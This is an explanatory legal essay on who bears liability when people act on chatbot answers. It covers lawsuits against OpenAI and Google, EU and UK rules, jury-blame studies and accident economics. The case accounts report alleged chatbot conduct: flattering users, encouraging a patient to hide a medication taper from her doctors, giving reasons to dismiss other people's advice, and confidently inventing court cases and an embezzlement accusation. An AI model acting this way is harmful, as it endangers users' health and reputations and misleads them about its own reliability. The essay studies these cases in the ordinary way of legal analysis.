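Scott Winters, a pastor, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. Press reports called the case the first of its kind, but Sam Nelson's parents had sued OpenAI over drug advice in May, also alleging defective design and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*.

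Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for everyday questions and gradually asked more about his health. In February 2025, he asked how to interpret a prostate test. ChatGPT allegedly asked whether the result was his and offered to help with a treatment plan. That June, he had severe dizzy spells, including one during a sermon. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told him he had a disorder of the nervous system, praised him for resting in a recliner, and suggested that his condition would not be serious until he had 8 to 10 more episodes. On July 13, 2025, he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs.

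Winters says his doctors linked the clots to his lack of movement and thought smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms. The possibility of earlier clots supports his claim that ChatGPT missed a dangerous condition, but makes it harder to show that the advice to rest caused the first clots. The emergency workers who examined him after the sermon told him he seemed stable, so a jury would have to decide how much earlier a doctor would have found the problem.

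His lawyers base the product claim on the chatbot's design as well as its false statements. They say that features such as flattery, a human manner and a memory of his illnesses and religious beliefs encouraged him to trust the advice. As a safer alternative, they propose ending conversations that involve a medical crisis, and they point out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted text. This focus on design fits the distinction in *Garcia*. However, in their paragraph on what consumers expect, they say that a chatbot should not encourage "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which has little to do with a missed blood clot.

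On failure to warn, Tech Justice Law says the on-screen notice telling users to check important information was too small and too general. ChatGPT advised Winters to see a healthcare provider in October 2024, but the lawyers say such reminders became rarer as he used it more. If that is right, he got fewer reminders as he came to depend on the product, when he needed them most. But this account comes from his own lawyers, who also quote two later replies that mentioned a neurologist and a "skilled provider".

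OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to Quartz. He pointed to the terms of service and said newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs a doctor. OpenAI also said that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind medical decisions oversimplifies those decisions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

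Winters did have other information. Members of his church urged him to go to the hospital, and his wife is a registered nurse. OpenAI could compare their advice to the warning on the painkiller box. Winters would answer that ChatGPT persuaded him to discount it, allegedly by telling him that most people, including well-meaning church members, did not understand his recovery. That exchange helps him against a misuse defense, because he told ChatGPT about the competing advice and it gave him a reason to ignore it. His damages may still be reduced for comparative fault.

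### The epilepsy lawsuit

The suit Bowen Wan's parents filed on October 27, 2026, over her death gives OpenAI more material for a misuse argument. Wan took 400 milligrams a day of lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. According to the complaint, ChatGPT drew up a schedule that cut the dose to zero in about 25 days. It also allegedly encouraged her to hide this from her doctors and praised her refusal of a blood test as "a very robust avoidance strategy", as IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* recounts.

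OpenAI could argue that a patient who stops a prescribed drug and hides it from her doctor has done much more than believe a false answer, because she has deliberately avoided the people who could protect her. The woman had already asked in May 2025 whether she could cut antidepressant pills without telling the doctor, and the chatbot agreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*. When she later asked about lamotrigine, ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision.

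Her parents can reasonably reply that patients often dislike the side effects of their medicines, so a developer can foresee questions about taking less. If the chatbot encouraged the secrecy, OpenAI can hardly call it an unforeseeable use. Wan also questioned the plan. Hindustan Times reports that *The New York Times* found she had raised concerns about lowering the dose at least 158 times. Like the nine participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment, she checked the answer with the system that had produced it. Winters likewise repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it was certain that he did not need a doctor.

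The medical examiner attributed Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and a test found the drug at about one-fifth of the low end of its usual range, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. These findings are consistent with the family's account but do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used an older model. It removed that model, GPT-4o, from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, the day after her estimated death, according to IBTimes UK.

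A change in OpenAI's usage policies may distinguish the two cases. Before October 29, 2025, the policies barred people from using ChatGPT to give medical advice to others, according to Tech Justice Law. The revised version also barred people from using it to get personalized medical advice without a licensed professional. Winters fell ill before this revision and Wan died after it, so OpenAI can point to a clearer breach in Wan's case. In January 2026, however, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions.

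### Is it misuse to follow a chatbot's advice?

Asking a chatbot for health advice is an ordinary use, as is asking for a tax deadline. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A company cannot plausibly call a use highly extraordinary when its own count shows so many customers doing it, whatever its terms of use say.

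The developer's best reply is that ordinary use includes asking a chatbot for advice but not acting on its answer alone. Similarly, a ladder's maker can tell people not to stand on the top rung. A chatbot might be safe to consult about a medicine before calling a pharmacist, and the developer says so on the screen. If the developer had to prevent every harm to people who skipped that call, it might stop the chatbot from discussing medicines at all, and people who cannot easily see a doctor would lose the most.

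That reply identifies a real drawback, but it does not turn over-reliance into misuse. People do stand on the top rung of a ladder, and its maker has to expect that. They also act on medical answers without checking them. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* cites a survey in which a third of Americans who had used AI to check symptoms said they would delay or skip care if it told them care was unnecessary. People may not do what they tell a survey, but the experiments on false answers also suggest that people act on AI answers without checking them.

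The ladder maker is still not liable for every fall. It can show that the ladder was as safe as reasonably possible, and a chatbot developer can make the same argument about its assistant. This argument, that the design was not defective, requires different evidence from the misuse argument. The developer would have to show how it tested medical answers, what alternatives it considered, and what drawbacks those would have had for users, whereas the misuse argument would let it concentrate on what the patient did.

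The warning on the painkiller box does little to change this, because a developer should expect some patients to ask about a warning they have just read and to believe an assistant that tells them not to worry. The man's case would look more like misuse if he had asked the assistant to ignore the warning and justify a decision he had already made.

### The new European rules

The European Union has addressed part of the threshold problem through legislation. Its Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It defines software as a product, which according to its introductory text includes AI systems and software used over the internet. OpenAI's argument about an intangible online service would therefore help it little under the directive. The directive can also cover a chatbot launched earlier if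 the developer substantially modifies it.

But the same introductory text says that information is not a product, and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. This leaves room for an argument based on *Krone*, a 2021 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice under the previous directive. An Austrian newspaper's health column had recommended treating rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was not part of the newspaper as a physical object. She could still sue under national rules based on fault.

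A developer could compare its software to the newspaper and its answers to the column. The comparison works best when a chatbot merely displays someone else's article. If the chatbot changed "minutes" to "hours" when summarizing a correct article, the software would have introduced the error. That seems closer to a medical device giving a wrong reading than to a newspaper printing a wrong column. The Court of Justice has not decided this question, and the phrase "information is not a product" could support either view.

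If the answer falls under the directive, foreseeable over-reliance will not excuse the developer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The introductory text extends foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as lapses of concentration by people operating machinery. It also says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court must presume a defect if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage, but a fluent false answer may not be an obvious malfunction.

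Article 13 still allows a court to reduce or remove the company's liability if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. In the medicine case, the man could therefore lose some of his compensation for ignoring a plain warning, or all of it in an extreme case.

The designer in the tax case could not recover her penalty under these rules. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses such as a tax penalty. American product liability law generally excludes such losses too. She would have to rely on a contract, consumer law or a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

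## What changes when the user is a professional or someone else is harmed?

In the tax and medicine cases, the person who trusts the chatbot is also the person who suffers. Suppose instead that the man on blood thinners asks his pharmacist about the painkiller. She asks a chatbot, believes its false answer and tells him the two drugs are safe together. He takes the painkiller and bleeds. The developer can still say that the user was careless, but the user was the pharmacist, and the man who was harmed had only followed her advice.

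A professional user's responsibility differs because she owes her customers a proper check of the chatbot's answer. If the person harmed is someone else who never relied on the chatbot, the developer can't blame that person for careless reliance. These two factors can occur separately. For example, someone who repeats a chatbot's answer to a friend has no professional duty but can still injure the friend.

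### Why courts punish lawyers for invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Roberto Mata sued an airline in New York because a serving cart had hit his knee. When the airline asked the court to dismiss the claim, his lawyers replied with a brief citing decisions that did not exist. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. When he asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT responded that it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases.

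Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm $5,000. He also made the lawyers write to Mata and to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. Castel did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. But the federal rules require lawyers to make reasonable enquiries before they sign and vouch for a filing, and LoDuca had signed this one without reading the cases. The lawyers made things worse by standing by the cases after neither the airline nor the court could find them.

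Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025 and has grown since. Many entries involve people without lawyers. The database includes only invented material that a court noticed and wrote about, so it does not show how often lawyers fail to check.

English judges take a similar line. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court warned that lawyers who cite invented cases risk referral to their regulator and even contempt proceedings. In a case it heard at the same time, a solicitor had cited 18 authorities that did not exist because he trusted research his client had done partly with AI. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on his client for the accuracy of legal research, and the solicitor became responsible for his client's over-reliance when he filed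 the work.

Professional training does not necessarily make people more cautious, since ChatGPT's standard warning made little difference to the medical students mentioned earlier. Courts are strict with lawyers because judges and opponents rely on a lawyer's signature and because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes.

These sanctions do not establish whether the developer is responsible. OpenAI was not a party to *Mata*, and Castel would have had the same reasons to fine the lawyers no matter how carefully OpenAI had built ChatGPT.

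### What the UK taskforce says about professionals

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks professionals may be liable for using AI carelessly or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists failure to verify output as one of the taskforce's examples. Whittaker explains that the standard is the ordinary one of reasonable skill and care.

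A pharmacist is compared with a competent pharmacist, so she could be at fault for trusting a chatbot and, one day, for ignoring one. Under this standard, the duty to check can shrink as tools improve. Nobody expects an accountant to redo a calculator's sums by hand. If pharmacists came to treat a drug-interaction checker the same way, and with good reason, its developer could no longer easily argue that the pharmacist should have caught the error.

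According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, strict product liability is unlikely to cover most of the AI tools that professionals use in England, so a customer harmed by a professional's use of one will usually have to prove that someone was careless.

### Who bears the loss after the professional has paid

A&O Shearman describes the taskforce's hospital example, in which the hospital trust has to compensate the patient first and then seek a contribution from the developer. In *New tech, old law*, Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) say the same of businesses that use AI tools.

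In England, such a claim depends on the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Someone who is liable for damage can recover a contribution from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The court divides the loss as it thinks just and equitable, and can excuse one side entirely or make that side pay everything.

The pharmacist would therefore have to show that the developer was itself liable to her customer, which her own liability neither proves nor disproves. She has a reasonable argument that it was, because the harm is a physical injury and the developer could foresee that people would act on answers about medicines.

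An accountant who gave the designer a wrong deadline from a chatbot would find it harder to make the developer share the loss. The designer's loss is purely financial and she never dealt with the developer, so the developer probably owed her no duty. If so, the accountant would bear the whole penalty, even if the developer had been far more careless. The accountant could sue the developer for her own loss, but the developer's terms probably limit the damages, and a court would consider her training when deciding whether her reliance was reasonable.

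The accountant ends up paying everything because the developer had no duty to her client. The fact that a professional pays everything therefore does not show that she alone was responsible.

### When a later mistake ends the developer's liability

The developer might go further and argue that the pharmacist's failure to check was a superseding cause, which would end the developer's liability. Courts rarely accept this argument if the later mistake was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless.

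In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had neglected to take his epilepsy medication had a seizure and crashed into a roadworks site in New York State. The car struck a worker, who was splashed with boiling enamel from a kettle. The contractor blamed the driver, but New York's highest court upheld the contractor's liability. It reasoned that a car entering the site was the danger a proper barrier should have guarded against, regardless of exactly how it happened.

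Responsibility is even less likely to shift to a person who merely fails to prevent harm. Under section 452 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, that failure does not ordinarily excuse whoever created the danger. The section makes an exception where all responsibility has passed to the other person, for instance through an agreement or a long lapse of time.

A pharmacist's belief in a chatbot's false answer is unlikely on its own to end the developer's liability, because there is so much evidence that people accept such answers. The developer would have a better argument if it had told her employer that the tool was giving wrong answers about blood thinners and she had kept using it for questions about them. It might also rely on a contract in which a pharmacy chain promised to have every answer verified, but it could hardly claim to be surprised if it knew the chain was ignoring that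 promise.

### Why the victim does not answer for the user's carelessness

Courts do not normally hold a victim responsible for someone else's carelessness. There are exceptions, such as when the careless person was the victim's employee acting in the course of work, but a customer does not employ his pharmacist. If the man's loss is $100,000 and he did nothing wrong, his damages are $100,000, though the pharmacist's carelessness may affect how much of that the man can collect from the developer.

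A Florida case about Tesla's driver-assistance system shows how fault can be split between a user and a developer when someone else is harmed. George McGee was driving with Autopilot on in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside it. In August 2025, a federal jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla, and assessed the losses at about $129 million. Florida makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share, so Tesla's part was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

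The jury did not reduce its assessment of the victims' losses because of McGee's inattention, but his share of the fault did reduce the compensation Tesla owed them. If the man with the bleeding sued in a place with Florida's rule and the jury put 67 percent of the fault on the pharmacist, he could collect only $33,000 from the developer. He would have to get the rest from her, and would bear the loss if she were uninsured or bankrupt. In England, he could usually collect the whole sum from either of them, so the developer would bear that loss instead. If both could pay, whichever one he collected from could seek a contribution from the other.

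### Walters v. OpenAI

False statements about people raise a further difficulty, because the harm depends on what readers believe. Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights in the United States. On May 3, 2023, his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had filed against Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT generated a false answer in which Walters was the defendant and had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of anything.

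OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what Riehl saw. He first pasted in passages of the real complaint, and ChatGPT summarized them correctly. He then opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a web link, and it replied that it could not open links. When he entered the link again, it claimed to have read the document and described an embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer, and when he tried once more, it named Walters.

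Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt this. He sat on the foundation's board and had both its press release about the lawsuit and the complaint itself. He knew Walters was not the treasurer. ChatGPT had given him answers before that he called "flat-out fictional", and there was a warning under the text box about inaccurate information about people. He searched for news of the accusation and found none. Then he called the head of the foundation, Alan Gottlieb, who told him it was made up. Riehl never published the story. It took him an hour and a half to establish that the summary was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

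The parties disputed whether Riehl had disbelieved ChatGPT's statements from the start. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted Riehl's testimony that he found the statements "very convincing" and was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl did not accept that ChatGPT lacked internet access, because it then wrote as if it had read the document. He wondered whether it had found a different lawsuit. On this account, ChatGPT's fluent but false statements made Riehl, a board member, doubt a friend of more than ten years until someone with direct knowledge corrected him.

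Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. She gave three grounds, each enough to defeat the claim:

- The output was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of fact without checking, and Riehl had not believed it.
- Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.
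- He had no damages to recover. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages.

On fault, Walters had argued that releasing a system known to invent facts was careless in itself. According to the extracts in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every error no matter how much care it had taken. She relied on unchallenged expert evidence that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. The post points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard against which a court then measures it.

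Under the first ground, a reader's skepticism protects the developer, which is odd but in one way sensible. Reputation depends on what other people think, so if the only reader rejects a false statement, the victim has lost nothing. Riehl's phone call protected Walters from harm and, for the same reason, OpenAI from liability.

But suppose the reader had been a sponsor with no inside knowledge, who believed the story and dropped Walters's radio show. Walters would then have a real loss, but OpenAI could still say that no reasonable reader would have believed the answer after so many warnings. If a court agreed, Walters would lose his claim because someone else had relied too much on the chatbot, even though he did not choose that reader and never saw the warnings.

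Cason's ruling need not go that far, because she stressed Riehl's own experience and the fact that the model's training data ended before the lawsuit began. It is also a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts. The think tank AEI defends the outcome as an incentive for companies to be open about their products' flaws. Walters compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story by saying that it may not be true. His argument is stronger than AEI's when the reader believes what the chatbot says, because the warning was never addressed to the person being talked about.

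English law could produce a similar result in a different way. Someone suing for defamation must prove serious harm to their reputation. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which discusses the taskforce's January 2026 draft, this requirement raises the question of whether people believe what an AI tells them.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court gave much less weight to readers' ability to check what they read. In January 2026, people who searched Google for the publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written summary above the ordinary results. It began by answering yes and said the company was known for dubious business practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The summary seems to have mixed up the publisher with other companies, and the article it cited first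 did not mention the publisher.

In its *Final Judgment* of May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I treated the summary as Google's own statement. Google had argued that it merely displayed other people's content, which under German case law would have made it liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The judges replied that the summary had its own wording and structure, and above all made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They added that the publisher could not have sued the owners of those pages, who had never made the accusation, so nobody would be answerable if Google was not.

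Google also argued that informed users know they must not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. Even assuming this was true, the court held that a speaker is still liable for a statement that readers could disprove by further research, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline even though some people read on. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), the summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. The judges also noted that Google's argument would make its summaries of little use, since readers would have to open every link anyway.

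The Munich and Georgia courts reached different results partly because the cases were different. Walters wanted damages and had to prove fault, while the publisher and its subsidiary in Munich asked only for an order to stop, which German law grants without proof of fault. Riehl had private knowledge and a warning on his screen, but the Munich judges were considering members of the public who had neither. The publishers had also complained to Google before going to court, whereas OpenAI learned of its error only when Walters sued. The courts do disagree about whether it matters that a careful reader could have checked the output, which in Munich did not weaken the victim's claim.

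Google said on June 12 that it would appeal, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*. It called the errors specific and narrow, and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google has some support from a Berlin court, which in early June treated AI summaries as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited liability. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* (2026) notes that the context was different. The case appears to be LG Berlin II (2026), in which a perfume trademark owner objected to summaries that listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. A summary that directs people to real shops is closer to a list of search results than one that falsely reports a fraud.

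### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A user who acts on a chatbot's answer can also harm a third party. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against an insurer, and the court had closed the case for good. She later uploaded her lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT said he was, according to the complaint as described in Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*. She fired her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself with ChatGPT's help, filing 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other notices and statements.

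Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) had to respond to these filings, and in March it sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, abusing the court process and practicing law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to Zeller, a corporate lawyer. The insurer points out that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's success on the bar exam. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* quotes Dela Torre describing ChatGPT as a tool "specifically designed to help" people without lawyers.

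OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts words, and that the company is not responsible for a woman breaking her own settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026). The argument that ChatGPT is a tool is a good answer to the claim about practicing law, but a weaker answer to the other claims, because the insurer has sued the company that made the tool.

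Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* considers the claims about the contract and the court process more promising. It says they require only that OpenAI's system foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else. That sounds more like negligence than like the claims the insurer made. In Illinois, interference with a contract requires that the defendant knew of the contract and intentionally induced someone to break it, and probably nobody at OpenAI had heard of Dela Torre's settlement. *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is really about product liability, but courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in product liability cases.

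OpenAI can't use Dela Torre's credulity as a defense against the insurer, which never trusted ChatGPT and could not stop her from trusting it. OpenAI would also struggle to call her decision to file the documents a superseding cause, since people ask for a draft motion in order to file it. Its better argument is that the court could already protect the insurer by rejecting hopeless motions and penalizing the person who files them, even one without a lawyer. That would deal with this dispute, but it would place the whole burden on a user who believed the tool was made for people like her.

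### Do people blame the nearest human?

Juries decide many of these questions in the United States, and they may not divide blame as legal theory suggests. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, Elish argued, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

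In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how lay people judge doctors who use AI. Each of 2,000 American adults read one of four stories in which a doctor's decision harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants judged a doctor who followed the advice more favorably than one who rejected it. When it recommended nonstandard treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection, even though that meant providing standard care.

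Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer on a scan. In the brain-bleed story, 56 percent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, compared with 73 percent when an AI had spotted the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50 percent sided with the patient, but the difference from 56 percent was small enough to be due to chance. The lung-cancer results were similar, at 65, 79 and 64 percent. When participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the brain-bleed patient fell from 73 to 49 percent.

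These findings fit part of Elish's claim. People judged a radiologist more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right, and showed little or no leniency to one who made the same mistake as the AI. But following an AI's conventional advice did protect the doctors in the study by Tobia and colleagues, so people do not always make the human take the blame for the machine. Both studies measured how harshly people judge the doctor, but because neither asked participants to divide blame between the doctor and the company that built the system, they cannot show whether the developer escapes blame when the doctor is judged harshly.

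Awad and colleagues came closer to that question in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). They described to participants fatal accidents in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When only one had erred, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. Elish's claim is therefore too broad for cases in which the machine alone failed, but it is better supported where the human also made a mistake. Over-reliance usually involves mistakes by both, because the chatbot gives a false answer and the user fails to check it.

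The Tesla jury considered both a careless driver and an imperfect machine. It assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, as Elish would have expected, but it also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors heard weeks of evidence about the company's choices, while participants in these experiments read only short stories. A developer that wants the user to take the blame has good reason to focus the case on what the user did, and the victim's lawyers have equally good reason to focus on how the company designed and tested the product.

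## Who can prevent the harm at lower cost?

Economists who study accident law mostly ask which rule would lead people to prevent the most harm at the least expense, whereas a jury dividing fault between a driver and a carmaker judges an accident that has already happened. For these economists, a user's failure to check a chatbot's answer matters because checking is one way to prevent harm. Testing by the developer is another, and the two have different costs.

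### The Hand formula

The best-known formula for judging carelessness comes from a case about a victim that had not looked after its own property. In January 1944, a deckhand and a harbormaster moving barges in New York Harbor failed to secure the lines of the barge *Anna C*. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller punctured the barge. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour.

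In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should bear part of a loss. He reasoned that a person who skips a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L).

Hand held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner recovered all of the collision damages, which an attendant could not have prevented, but only two-thirds of the loss from the sinking. Hand also accepted that an attendant must go ashore sometimes, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". A chatbot user likewise cannot spend all day checking answers.

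### When is it careless not to check?

Suppose an assistant gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, and fully checking an answer takes $2 worth of the user's time. If a wrong answer would cost her $500, her expected loss from not checking is $500 divided by 1,000, or 50 cents. That is less than the $2 check, so relying on the answer is reasonable. If a wrong answer would cost her $50,000, the expected loss is $50, and not checking is careless.

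The result changes as the assistant improves:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Expected loss with $500 at stake | Expected loss with $50,000 at stake | A $2 check is worthwhile if she could lose more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.50 | $50 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.05 | $5 | $20,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.005 | $0.50 | $200,000 |

With $50,000 at stake, a user who skips the check is careless at the first two error rates but reasonable at the third. A developer that makes its assistant more reliable therefore weakens its argument that users should have checked. It will face fewer claims, but a larger share of them will come from people who had good reason to trust the answer.

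These figures hold only if a check catches every error. If it catches only half, it saves $25 of the $50, and the experiments on web searching suggest that many checks are far from perfect.

The probability also has to be the chance that this particular answer is wrong, given what the user knows. Suppose the designer in the tax case risks a $1,000 penalty. If the chatbot makes one error in 1,000 answers, her expected loss is $1, so a $2 check isn't worth it. But if looking up the deadline takes a minute and costs her only 50 cents, she should do it, so the result in her case depends on a small difference in the cost of checking. If she has the tax authority's letter on her desk, the chance that the chatbot is wrong might be 90 percent. Her expected loss is then $900, and she only has to read the letter to check the answer.

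The formula gives a less favorable result for the man in the medicine case. If a false answer could cost him $100,000 and one answer in 1,000 is false, his expected loss is $100. A call to a pharmacist might cost him $5 of his time, so he should make it even if the painkiller's box has no warning, unless the error rate is below one in 20,000. His best defense is that he didn't know how badly the two drugs could interact, though he presumably suspected some danger, since he asked about the combination.

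Hand's formula also accounts for how likely the error is and how easily the user could have caught it, unlike the UK taskforce's principle about obviously serious consequences.

### Precautions on both sides

Hand's formula judges one person's precaution at a time, but a developer and a user can each reduce the same risk. Economists describe their joint problem as keeping this sum as low as possible:

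*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*L*

Here *x* is what the developer spends on care, such as testing the assistant or connecting it to an official source, and *y* is what the user spends, mostly in time. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either party takes more care, and *L* is the loss if one happens. The aim is not to eliminate accidents, because beyond some point extra care costs more than it saves.

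Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives a numerical example about injurers and victims. With a developer and a user in their places and a loss of $100, it looks like this:

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 15% | $15 | $15 |
| User only | $2 | 12% | $12 | $14 |
| Developer only | $3 | 10% | $10 | $13 |
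| Both | $5 | 6% | $6 | $11 |

The total is lowest when both take care. Whether they do depends on who pays for the accident.

- With no liability, the developer saves its $3, because it never pays for an accident. The user bears the losses, so she spends $2 to reduce her expected loss from $15 to $12. The total is $14.
- Under strict liability, the developer pays for every accident and so takes care. The user expects full compensation and has no reason to check. The total is $13.
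- Under negligence, the developer pays only if it was careless, so it spends $3 to avoid liability. The user then bears whatever losses remain, so she takes care too. The total is $11.
- Under strict liability with a contributory negligence defense, the user must take care to keep her claim. The developer pays for the remaining accidents, so it takes care as well. The total is again $11.

According to Shavell, Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) was the first to prove the general result that negligence and strict liability with a defense of contributory negligence both lead both sides to take the right amount of care, if courts set the required level of care correctly. Shavell adds that comparative fault does too. Each side expects the other to be careful, and so expects to bear the whole loss if it alone is careless. In this model, the percentages of fault that courts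 assign therefore don't affect how people behave.

Of the last two rules in the list, negligence leaves the remaining $6 of expected loss with the careful user, while strict liability with the defense leaves it with the careful developer. Both rules produce the same care, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, such as fairness, insurance or what courts can find out.

Under negligence, a court has to work out what the developer could have done, and Shavell points out that courts have particular trouble judging research and design decisions. A company that looks into a safety improvement may create evidence that one was possible, which might not exist if it had never looked. A developer could therefore have a reason not to measure how often its assistant gets drug interactions wrong. Strict liability removes that reason, because the developer pays for the errors whether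 or not it has measured them.

### One fix or a million checks

The developer has an advantage of scale, because one fix can protect every user. Suppose a million people ask an assistant about a tax deadline, each with $500 at stake, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. By the same formula, a user who skips the $2 check isn't careless, because the expected loss is only 50 cents. Together, though, the users can expect to lose $500,000, and checking every answer would cost them $2 million. If the developer could remove the error for $100,000, or 10 cents per user, it would be careless not to.

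This works best for errors that recur, such as an outdated deadline or a missing drug warning. A mistake caused by the wording of one conversation is harder to prevent, and changing a model to prevent it can cause new errors elsewhere.

The user has the advantage of knowing what depends on the answer. If 10,000 of the million users have $50,000 at stake instead of $500, their expected losses come to another $500,000, and they could check their answers for $20,000 in total. The developer cannot identify these users if everyone types the same question, but it could have the assistant ask what the answer is for, or recommend a check when an error would be expensive.

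In the medicine case, the man named his blood thinner in his question to the assistant, so the developer can hardly argue that only the user knew about the danger.

Checking also tends to help people other than the one who does it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes this point about deployers. A business that verifies AI output produces tools and knowledge that others can use, but it pays for all the work and receives only a small part of the benefit. Businesses therefore check too little unless they bear the full cost of the harm. Similarly, a user who finds and reports a wrong deadline may spare thousands of strangers a penalty but gets nothing for it. The developer is better placed to collect such reports and act on them.

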